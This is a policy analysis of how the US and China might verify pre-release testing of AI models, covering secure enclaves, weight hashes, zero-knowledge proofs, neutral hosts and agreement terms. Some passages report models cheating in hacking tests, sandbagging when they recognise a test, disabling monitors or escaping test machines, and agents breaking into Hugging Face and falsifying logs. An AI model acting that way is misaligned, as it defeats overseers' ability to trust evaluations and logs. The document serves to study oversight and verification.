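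It is also harder to test a model without learning its secrets than to count missiles without learning how to build one, because a tester who holds a model's weights has the model. But Coe and Vaynman think inspection is safer at civilian companies than at military bases, because there are fewer unrelated secrets to expose. A tester at a company like OpenAI or DeepSeek would be unlikely to discover the location of a missile.

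The United States can examine published Chinese models by downloading them, but China cannot do this with closed American models. During the Cold War, the United States wanted inspections because it thought its open society put it at a disadvantage, and the Soviet Union resisted them. By the same reasoning, China should now want inspections more than the United States does, at least for released models, though it has not publicly asked for them.

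The United States also rejected a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's training methods presumably deserve at least as much protection as that information.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Two states consider testing each other's models. Each has a chance *p* of detecting a breach by the other, such as a dangerous ability that a developer has concealed, and detection is worth *B*. Each also loses *L*, because the other side's testers learn some of its secrets. A state accepts if *p* × *B* is greater than *L*. With *B* set at 10, one of the states faces these choices:

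| Kind of access | *p* | *L* | Net gain (*pB* − *L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box: questions and answers only | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| White-box: sight of the weights | 0.8 | 9 | −1 |
| A protected facility that hides the weights | 0.7 | 3 | 4 |

White-box access detects the most, but it leaks too much to be worth using. The protected facility detects nearly as much and leaks far less, so this state prefers it.

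Now suppose the other state has the better models. Its secrets are worth more to its rival, so even a small leak does it a lot of harm, and it loses 8 in the same facility. Its net gain is 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1, so it refuses. The two states would gain 3 between them, but nobody can force the leading state to take part, so testing happens only if each state expects to gain.

The two states could still reach an agreement in four ways. If the leading state loses 2 by granting black-box access, its net gain is 1 and its rival's is 2, so they may settle for this weaker test. The trailing state could also offer an unrelated concession in exchange for the facility. A concession worth 2 would leave the trailing state with a net gain of 2 and the leading state with 1. A serious incident could also make detection more valuable. If it raised *B* from 10 to 12, the leading state would gain 0.4 and accept.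 Finally, better technology lowers *L* directly.

### A fingerprint of the weights

The tool that takes the least computation is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. A developer could give the tester the hash of a model's weights before the test. The machine running the test would compute the hash again to confirm that the weights matched, and anyone who later obtained the weights could do the same. An ordinary computer can hash a model with a trillion parameters in about an hour or less.

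A hash shows only whether two files are identical, not what a model can do. A developer who compresses a model to save money gets a new hash, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. The tester also has to trust the machine, because a developer who controls it could report the hash of one model and run another.

### A machine that neither side can look into

A secure enclave is meant to solve that problem. It is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and a tester can share one:

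1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, which let anyone recognise that chip's signature.
2. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software and signs the list.
3. The developer and the tester each compare the list with the software they agreed on. If anything differs, they send nothing.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
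5. Once both have approved the code, the machine runs the test and gives the result to whichever side they have chosen, or to both.
6. The machine shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

A developer may also want to keep secret the code that runs its model, while the tester needs to know that this code will not leak the test questions. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. These are basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data anywhere.

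In their trial, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, which ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from the unused reserve of a safety benchmark made by MLCommons, an industry group, and covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyber attacks and violent crime. AVERI, a research institute, encrypted the questions and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

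This was a large step from the first pilot in 2024, in which the British institute and Anthropic used five questions and GPT-2, then five years old. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of under 5% for the extra computing, but did not measure it. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. Testing a frontier model would also require many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues leave as a next step.

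The protection was weaker than the description suggests. Google could not easily rebuild its software from public components, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside had inspected. Outsiders also could not reproduce every part of the operating system from its source code, and Google's own service checked the computer's signature. AVERI had little reason to suspect Google, but a Chinese institute in its place would have had to trust a single American company that made the model, owned the computer and checked its signature.

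### Why the questions need protection

Testers have two reasons to hide their questions. The first is to keep developers from training on them, which is why CAISI keeps PortBench secret. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined.

The questions can also be dangerous to reveal. A reader could learn from a good set of questions about pathogens which steps are difficult, and a realistic hacking test may contain an unfixed software flaw. An enclave could keep such questions from the developer, but the NSA seems very unlikely to load its classified benchmark onto any machine that Chinese officials had helped set up.

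Hiding the model's answers is harder. Developers fear that a tester who keeps them will use them for distillation. Releasing only a final score solves this, much as the sensor at the missile factory did. But the British institute has found models cheating in its hacking tests, which a score alone would not show. The two sides could perhaps agree on a program that reads the full record inside the enclave and reports the score along with any signs of cheating, though they would then have to trust that program.

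### Whose chip?

An enclave protects the users' secrets as long as the chip's maker and the computer's operator do not collude against them. That is a reasonable assumption for a British tester and an American developer, but much less so between Washington and Beijing, because governments can pressure companies. Chinese regulators have already accused Nvidia of putting back doors in a chip, which Nvidia denied. Anthropic would be at least as unwilling to load its weights onto a Huawei chip.

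Security also depends on who has the machine. Nvidia's stated protection for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a page from the software company noze. An intelligence service with the computer in its own building could carry out such an attack.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a "mutually verified data center", possibly in a neutral place, where both countries check the hardware and software before either uses them. The two countries might, for example, buy chips at random and take some apart, so that a manufacturer could not prepare a special one for them. That would not help against a flaw present in every chip. The lowest layer of a chip's software is closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild and check it, although Trask and colleagues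 point out that every customer gets the same version.

A neutral organisation could run the facility, and Singapore's institute has had some practice. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party can in principle remove the conflict between openness and security, because it can see everything and report only whether someone has cheated. But both sides must believe that it is impartial and that the other side has not infiltrated it, and the second condition failed in Iraq.

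*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building such guarantees into the chips that train models. A developer could then prove that it had run agreed tests at regular intervals during training. This would give an outsider some of the information that an evaluator inside the laboratory would have. The proposal is for future hardware, though its privacy features resemble those of existing enclaves.

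### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Mathematics can replace some of this trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a particular model produced a particular answer to a particular question.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a special kind of hash of the weights that fixes the model without revealing it. It then writes out every step of the calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to those as well. The person checking the proof tests random combinations of the equations, and a single false step would almost certainly make one of these combinations fail. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance of a false proof passing at about one in 10³¹, under standard assumptions.

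Such proofs used to be practical only for small models. An older system, zkLLM, needs 388.3 seconds to prove one answer from a model with 7 billion parameters, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Newer methods are faster or cover larger models, but each has a drawback. Solberg describes his own system and FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes checking only a random sample of the calculation.

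| System | Size of model | Measured cost | Main drawback | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | Gradually leaks the weights | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters | 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the text | By default, each proof covers one token of the answer | Solberg; Song |
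| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds for one proof | At its default setting, misses cheating on just under half the work | Song |

Each proof in Solberg's system reveals a little about the model's weights, and after about 20,000 proofs a reader could reconstruct them. That leak is a serious problem for this kind of testing. The British hacking tests described earlier could use up to 1.9 billion tokens per model, which at 4,096 tokens per proof would require about 460,000 proofs, more than 20 times the number needed to reconstruct the weights.

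At Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents per proof, the whole test would cost about $30,000 and take one chip around 16 months, or 100 chips about five days. These are rough estimates for a model much smaller than the best ones, but they suggest that cost is no longer the main objection. Solberg recommends his system for open models, whose weights are already public, while FlashProve hides the weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI* presents a method that takes much less computation, which checks one path through the network instead of the whole calculation. Checking a proof takes about 12 milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the weights.

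Most of these systems also run the proof on a slightly different model from the one customers use. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the order of the additions, so the proof needs a version of the model that works in exact whole numbers. Solberg's version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Small differences can add up over a long hacking attempt. Song tries to avoid this by checking that the ordinary calculation is correct within a margin of error.

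Proofs about how developers trained a model are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested them on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Producing a proof for a 512-token challenge took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. Committing to the weights took longer, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. If that rate held, committing to a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half, though a developer would have to do it only once per model.

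None of these proofs hides the tester's questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them. A tester with dangerous questions would still need an enclave, and would therefore have to trust the maker of its chip.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

British reviewers of Huawei's code struggled to show that the code matched what was running on the equipment in use. Hashes solve this problem for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads DeepSeek's next model could compare its hash with that of the model the testers saw.

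The public sees only the text that a closed model produces. Song lists ways a company could save money without its customers noticing, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high, compressing the weights or giving the model less time to reason. A company could also change the hidden instructions that accompany every question. Some differences between the tested and public versions are innocent. For example, testers often get a version without safeguards that was never meant for the public, so an agreement would have to cover the hashes of both versions.

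An inspector can check that the company is using the right model by recording some of its answers and running the same questions again on a trusted machine. If the company uses the wrong model for a share *s* of its answers, and the inspector rechecks *n* answers at random, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. If one answer in ten comes from the wrong model, 50 checks catch it 99.5% of the time. If one in a thousand does, 50 checks catch it only 5% of the time, and the inspector would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. Sampling is therefore good at finding a general switch to a cheaper model but poor at finding a dangerous version given to one customer.

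The trusted machine needs the weights, the full conversation and the random numbers that the model used, so it has to be somewhere both sides trust. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network recorders on a rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a similar testbed, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures. Both descriptions come from people who build the systems and want others to fund such work. Lucid's arrangement is more reassuring because the attackers control the test plan.

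### Models that recognise a test

Besides behaving better when they recognise a test, models may perform below their ability on dangerous tasks. A developer could train a model to underperform, or it could happen unintentionally.

A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model might hide what it can do. Suppose, for illustration, a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability, and the test detects that ability 90% of the time when it is present. A clean result should lower the tester's estimate to about 2%. If a model with the ability hides it half the time, the same result lowers the estimate only to 12%.

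The problem is worse for a foreign tester. CAISI can ask Anthropic's engineers how they trained a model and can come back later with more tests. With an unreleased Chinese model, it might have two weeks and no way to tell an accident from a deception. A Chinese institute testing an Anthropic model would be in the same position. Secret questions help somewhat, because developers cannot prepare a model for specific questions they have never seen, but the model might still detect that it is being tested.

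Enclaves and proofs can show that the model gave a certain answer, but not that it was the best answer the model could have given. Harack and colleagues list such underperformance among the open-ended problems of evaluating models. Access to the model's inner workings may help, and a tester could study them inside an enclave if the developer approved the code. That would make the enclave more useful, but it would also prolong the negotiations over it.

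### Can commitments about AI be verified?

Harack and colleagues conclude that many agreements are verifiable today and that more could be within a few years. They reach this conclusion even though they assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms will improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. Their findings contradict, at least in part, people who doubt that an agreement with China is possible, who often argue that nobody could verify it.

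| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

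The sceptics are therefore right about today if they mean rules on how a country trains and uses AI in its data centres. The "yes" after five years is a forecast that depends on governments paying for and installing special hardware. Sharing knowledge, which covers levels one and two of the scale, does well partly because there is less to verify. Harack and colleagues say the main worry is that the other side will misuse what it learns.

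An agreement to test models before release would be easier to verify than much of what they consider, because the developer hands over a known model and wants it to pass. The evidence above suggests that some of the individual promises would be easier to verify than others.

| Promise | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|
| The published weights are the ones that testers saw | Now, with a hash |
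| An open model got this score on a public test | Now, by running the test again |
| A closed model got this score on secret questions | In prototype, on a small model and one chip |
| This answer came from the model the developer committed to | In prototype, with limits on what each proof covers |
| The public service runs the model that passed | In prototype |
| The developer followed the agreed training plan | In early experiments |
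| The model showed everything it can do | No |
| The developer has no more dangerous model elsewhere | No |
| The tester kept no secret copy of what it learned | Partly, if an enclave releases only a score |

Some AI commitments can be verified, but not the ones a suspicious government would care about most. A country could submit every commercial model for testing and keep a better one for its intelligence service, and no test of the submitted models would reveal the secret one.

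An agreement could still be worth having, because inspection does not have to be perfect to deter cheating. Its value would depend on what the two sides wanted from it. Washington could learn a good deal from a test in a protected facility about whether Moonshot's next public model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, but it would still have to rely on spies to find out what AI the Chinese army has.

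## What an agreement on pre-release testing would have to settle

The two governments would have to agree on who does the testing, which models they test, and what happens when a model fails. Even perfect technology would not settle these terms, and the main published proposals contain little about them. Most proposals cover only the exchange of methods, which is level one of the scale. The most ambitious ones are meant to slow AI development as a whole, with testing before release as a minor part.

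### The published proposals

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends keeping to non-technical subjects, such as incident reporting and the "red lines" at which a model's abilities become worrying. It warns that a test can double as training material. A hacking test consists of tasks and a way of scoring them, so a developer can make a model better at hacking by rewarding it for high scores. RAND considers the objection that Chinese researchers would discover most of these methods anyway, and replies that a lead of even a few months could matter. That reply applies to secret tests but is weaker for methods that are already public, and UK AISI gives away much of its testing software.

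Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers of cooperation: it could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let a rival plant a back door in shared software. They consider shared protocols and research on verification safer than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations, though they don't advise against either. Testing is therefore among the riskier kinds of cooperation, but the risk depends largely on whose tests the two sides use. If both run tests that anyone can download, neither learns much that it could not have learned alone.

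In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) wants the two countries to share approaches to testing without waiting for a treaty. He calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each country would improve its own safeguards out of self-interest, and the talks would show each side how well the other understands the risks. His example of something to share is a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer but only 2 percent more capable.

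Sheehan also thinks Washington should refuse if Beijing offers to do more on safety only in exchange for chips, because a half-hearted concession would not make anyone's models safer. This seems right for safety work, which outsiders can't easily measure, but less so for access. When Beijing opened audit papers to keep Chinese companies listed in New York, inspectors could tell within weeks whether it was keeping its promise, whatever its motives.

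The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before the September talks, proposes a hotline, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" and a working group on how each side uses testing. It also recommends that both countries publish their research on controlling models, and suggests that the United States might gain from publishing some of its own even if China does not. RAND cautions that research into the inner workings of models has occasionally led to more efficient models that are no safer.

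The proposed working group would also discuss what the think tank describes as a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The phrase seems to come from a post by CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks. If so, the post is the closest China has come to publicly offering joint tests. But a broadcaster's post does not commit the government, and "joint testing" could mean level three or level five.

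The post also demanded that Washington first investigate its own companies, publish its rules for identifying dangerous models and accept outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers this condition mostly met. That assessment is generous, because the American framework was still secret in October.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss encounters at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, regularly share information about risks, set up procedures for reporting incidents and review each incident. The dialogue would reach level two if the shared information included test results. IFP, an American think tank, wants the existing US-China dialogue to produce joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities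 and to prepare ways of verifying them.

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit. The paper discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that outsiders can check, and describes three complementary approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. For a test before release, oversight could mean an inspector in the room, a proof could be a hash of the weights, and infrastructure could be a computer that both sides have examined. The researchers say the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

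The most drastic proposal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, is for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances by restricting the scale of training and some kinds of research (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, explains the focus on computing. Ideally, countries might approve each model on the basis of a "safety case", a structured argument that it is safe, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough for this to work. Level six has the same problem, because the two sides would have to agree on what counts as safe before Beijing could delay the release of an American model.

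AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the laboratories, with read-only access to company messages and work logs. It argues that this needs no new technology, only political will. But such inspectors would learn much of what OpenAI knows about training models, and fear of this is one reason political will is lacking.

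| Proposal | How far it goes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Part of level one | More reliable Chinese models may also find more military uses |
| Sheehan | Level one | Some testing methods show how to build a dangerous ability |
| Center for American Progress | Level one, with joint tests to discuss | China gets American research on controlling models |
| Godek and Elmgren | Up to level two | Each side admits failures to a rival |
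| Shih and colleagues | Ways of checking claims, useful from level three up | Depends on the method |
| AI Frontiers | Deeper than level five | Inspectors learn a laboratory's secrets |
| Scher and colleagues | Beyond level six | Both countries give up some of the technology's benefits |

### Who would do the testing

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, meaning that the people who know how to test models are usually not the people who can give orders.

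| Body | What it offers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The most experience in the US government of testing frontier models | No power over releases |
| NSA | A formal role under the June order | It is an intelligence agency |
| US Energy Department | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024 | Its experience is mostly nuclear |
| CAC | Power over public AI services in China | It has concentrated on content and data |
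| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | A network that includes leading Chinese institutes | It does not test models itself |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Its own tests and risk framework | No power over releases |

CnAISDA's founders call it China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, so it looks like the obvious partner for CAISI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found, however, that its main function was to represent China abroad. CAISI's small budget is also a problem. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put it at $15 million a year, about a sixth of what they give for its British counterpart. The Associated Press figure for CAISI is lower.

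Dividing the job would probably work best. Bessent and He Lifeng could sign the agreement, CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could run the tests, and the CAC could deal with Chinese companies. An earlier official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue under the next American president, and the Asia Society attributes this mainly to a lack of technical institutions supporting it.

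Companies could also test each other's models without the governments. Before the September talks, Washington reportedly suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information about attacks. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed this year to stress-test each other's public models. Anthropic and Moonshot are unlikely to agree on testing unreleased models when two companies in the same city couldn't conclude a deal for public ones.

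### Which models, and when

The simplest rule would cover every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, used in both the withdrawn American export rule and China's October draft, would at first have covered no Chinese models. The European threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the largest Chinese models, along with some that pose little danger. A two-step rule might work better: models above 10²⁵ would take a short public test, and only those that score highly would go through the full review.

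If each government decides which of its own companies' models qualify for testing, it can leave out a model it doesn't want tested. But if the governments decide together, each has to tell its rival about unannounced models. A published threshold would give them less discretion over which models qualify. For open-weight models, the other government could also run the short test after release to check whether it should have been notified.

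The US government might not know about a model in time to give notice. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report dangerous capabilities to the government. An agreement would need either such a law or a promise from each company to report them.

The two sides would also have to define "release", because it could mean early access for trusted partners, the launch of a public service or the publication of the weights. The safest rule would require testing before anyone outside the developer and its testers uses the model, and a separate check before the developer publishes the weights.

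### What the tests look for

Trump was asked after Shenzhen what he meant by "minimal" guardrails, and said that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters.

The Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may be the easiest subject for technical exchanges, because neither government wants others to acquire them. Hacking is more sensitive, because each side would worry about revealing its own methods. Loss of control concerns both governments, but Chinese writers use the term in several senses. The agreement could instead list specific behaviours, such as a model leaving the test computer, disabling a monitor or copying itself without permission.

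Both sides should leave political content out of joint tests, although each checks for it at home. It has little to do with preventing a catastrophe, and including it would probably lead to an argument about censorship.

### Access, staff and place

The agreement would have to specify which version of a model the testers get, whether they see its weights, how many questions they may ask it and whether the developer sees those questions. Protective technology could simplify some of these choices, but the negotiators would still have to make them.

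The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 is a useful precedent because it let countries fly unarmed planes over each other's territory with sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the country being flown over could inspect the plane or supply its own. An AI agreement could similarly specify a test program that both sides have read and let the developer run it on its own computers. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a back door.

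Testing could take place at home, on the developer's servers over the internet, at the developer's offices or in a third country. Remote testing avoids the need for visas, but other rules may restrict it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. An ordinary chatbot account is different from a rented server, but Chinese testers who needed to run their own software beside an American model might need an exemption.

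Each side would want to approve the other's staff by name and exclude intelligence officers. Chinese engineers would also need a written assurance from Beijing that taking part in an approved test does not count as espionage.

### Who sees the results

Testers could report a pass or fail, a score, or the full record of what the model did. The more they report, the easier it is to check their work, but the more a rival learns about the model. As a compromise, testers could send scores to both governments and let the rival government read a few full records on a screen without taking copies, as the American auditors do with sensitive Chinese papers.

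Testers should tell the developer about any flaw almost immediately, since only the developer can fix it, and tell the public once the developer has had time to do so. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says the incident channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A testing agreement's durability would depend on this too.

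The two governments would find it harder to agree on how they may use the results. If a test showed that Moonshot's model helped people make pathogens, American officials could hardly promise to ignore that result when deciding what their agencies may buy. But Moonshot has little reason to take part unless the agreement also requires them to count a good result in the company's favour.

### When a model fails

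*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, does not say what should happen when one side catches the other in a violation. A testing agreement would have to specify what happens next even when neither side has cheated, because an honest test can find that a model is dangerous.

| Response | Level | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The testers inform the developer, who decides | Five | The developer can release the model anyway |
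| The home government asks for a delay | Five | The request may be only a formality |
| The home government must stop the release | Five, with a duty added | Washington has no standing power to do this |
| The foreign government can stop the release | Six | Neither side has shown any sign of accepting it |

If both governments promised to stop unsafe releases, China could mostly keep the promise under its existing rules for public services, while the United States would need a new law. Beijing might fairly call such a deal unequal. The two governments could instead promise to use the powers they already have, which would be a weaker but more honest commitment.

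The agreement would also have to define what counts as failing a test, and the same standard would not suit every model. A closed model that is good at hacking may be acceptable if its safeguards work and the company monitors its customers. The same ability is more dangerous in an open-weight model because users can remove the safeguards. A sensible rule would therefore be stricter for open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington had written the rule to hurt Chinese companies, even though the technical reason for it is sound.

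### Disputes, suspected cheating and withdrawal

Competent testers can get quite different scores from the same model, so if their results disagree, they should first repeat the test with the same settings. If the results still differ, a third institute could run the test. The agreement should specify who pays for the retesting and whether the model's release is delayed until it is finished.

Suspected cheating is harder to handle because, as Harack and colleagues describe, it is difficult to prove a negative. China could not prove that it has no better model hidden. An accusation should therefore be specific enough to answer, such as a claim that a named service runs a different model from the one tested in March.

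*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Some are built into chips or attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Much of the technology is immature. Whistleblowing doesn't depend on it, but a Chinese engineer who told an American agency about a concealed model would probably go to prison.

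Either government should be able to leave after a notice period, perhaps six months. The agreement would have to specify what happens to unfinished tests and stored answers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists proof of secure erasure among the supporting technologies that some forms of verification need. An agreement could also expire after a year unless both sides renewed it. That would make signing less risky, but any dispute over tariffs could prevent renewal.

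### Models that an agreement would miss

Both governments would almost certainly exempt military models from testing. But the military and the public can use the same model, so the exemption should end once a company offers the model to civilians.

Models used only inside a company leave a larger gap, because both countries tie their reviews to a release or a public service. Such models can still do harm. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. An agreement could require notice when a company starts using a very capable model internally, but the other side would find it very hard to check compliance.

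A company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, so the agreement could require it to offer the model as a service for a few weeks first and publish the weights only after the tests are complete. Moonshot voluntarily followed roughly this order with Kimi K3. The rule would matter less if more Chinese models stayed closed. In July, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed, though the October export draft suggests the opposite.

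Companies also adjust closed models after release, so often that retesting every change would be impractical. The two sides could repeat the short public test after each major update, and repeat the full review only if the score rises sharply. This would still miss most changes to open-weight models, because people outside the company make them.

### A neutral host

A neutral host would be most useful at level five, where testers need a place that neither government controls.

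Beijing has its own candidate, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promoted the idea in November 2025, with a headquarters planned in Shanghai. By September 2026 he had given the opening speech at its launch, according to the Center for American Progress. The center describes WAICO as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance. WAICO exists at least formally, but there is no sign yet that it has testers or the power to inspect models. Even if it had both, Washington would hardly regard a Chinese-led body in Shanghai as neutral.

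The United Nations has more legitimacy but little capacity to test models. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a UN brief by scientific advisers, argues that developers' own reports cannot replace outside oversight. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but the panel assesses research and does not inspect companies. Trump's opposition to global regulation also makes a UN testing body unlikely while he is president.

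Singapore has the most relevant experience, but in November it moved closer to Washington by signing the American-led declaration on AI supply chains that Beijing criticised. Britain, Japan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and others also signed, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Beijing might still accept Singapore, which has close ties to both China and the United States. Switzerland hosted the 2024 talks and did not sign the declaration, but it would probably need to bring in testers from elsewhere.

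### Thirty days at level three

Suppose Anthropic plans to launch a closed model in 30 days, and Moonshot plans to publish the weights of another model on the same day. The companies and institutes in this example are real, but the events and scores are invented. The governments have already agreed on 200 hacking tasks, which CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory each run in their own country.

| Day | What happens |
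|---|---|
| 1 | Each company notifies its own government. The Shanghai laboratory sends CAISI a hash of Moonshot's weights |
| 2–5 | Both institutes run the tasks on GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and compare scores |
| 6–18 | CAISI tests Anthropic's model and the Shanghai laboratory tests Moonshot's |
| 19–21 | The testers read the records for signs of cheating and repeat doubtful runs |
| 22 | The institutes exchange scores |
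| 23–29 | The companies fix what they can |
| 30 | Planned release |
| 31 onwards | CAISI downloads Moonshot's weights, checks the hash and repeats the tests |

The comparison on days 2–5 shows whether the two institutes measure the same thing, but they must allow for chance. If GLM-5.2 solves about 40% of the tasks and each institute tries each task once, the standard error of a score is at most √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is at most 4.9 points, so a gap of nearly 10 points could be due to chance. With five attempts per task, that margin falls to about 4 points. An agreement that only required the same tests would leave the two sides to argue later about how many attempts to make and how large a gap to allow.

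On day 22, neither institute should be able to change its score after seeing the other's. Each can first send a hash of its results combined with random text, so that nobody can work out the score by trying every possibility. They then exchange the results.

Suppose the agreed warning line is 40%, and Anthropic's model scores 70% and Moonshot's 45%. Anthropic can still launch if its safeguards hold. The Shanghai laboratory asks Moonshot to offer its model only as a service for another month while engineers try to reduce the model's hacking ability.

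CAISI has to trust the Chinese score until Moonshot publishes the weights, and can then check it within days. Chinese testers could never check the American score in the same way, because they would not get Anthropic's model without its safeguards. Level three therefore requires longer-lasting trust from Beijing than from Washington, although its terms appear equal.

### Thirty days at level five

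At level five, CAISI also tests Moonshot's model and the Shanghai laboratory tests Anthropic's. Most of the paperwork has to be done before day 1, because visas, any export licences and contracts with the companies could easily take longer than 30 days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each company notifies both governments and supplies hashes of the versions for testing and for release |
| 2–5 | The companies inspect the foreign testers' software, and the testers try it on GLM-5.2 |
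| 6–19 | Foreign testers question the models over the internet, while each home government runs its own tests |
| 20 | Foreign access ends, and the testers seal or delete their records as agreed |
| 21 | The testers send their findings to the developer and both governments |
| 22–27 | The company makes repairs, and the foreign testers get two days to check them |
| 28 | The home government and the company decide whether to go ahead, after hearing any foreign objection |
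| 30 | Planned release |

Reciprocal pre-release testing would let the Chinese side check Anthropic's model for itself and let CAISI see Moonshot's a few weeks earlier than it otherwise would, but the two sides would have to agree on more terms.

| Subject | Level three | Level five |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Each company deals with its own government | Foreign testers also need the company's consent, and possibly visas and licences |
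| The model | It stays with the developer and its home tester | The two sides must agree which version foreigners may question |
| Number of questions | Each country decides | The agreement must set a limit |
| Answers | They stay at home | The agreement must say who keeps them and for how long |
| Newly found flaws | The home tester reports them | The agreement must prevent foreign testers from hiding them |
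| Accidents | The home country is responsible | The agreement must say who is liable and who warns whom |

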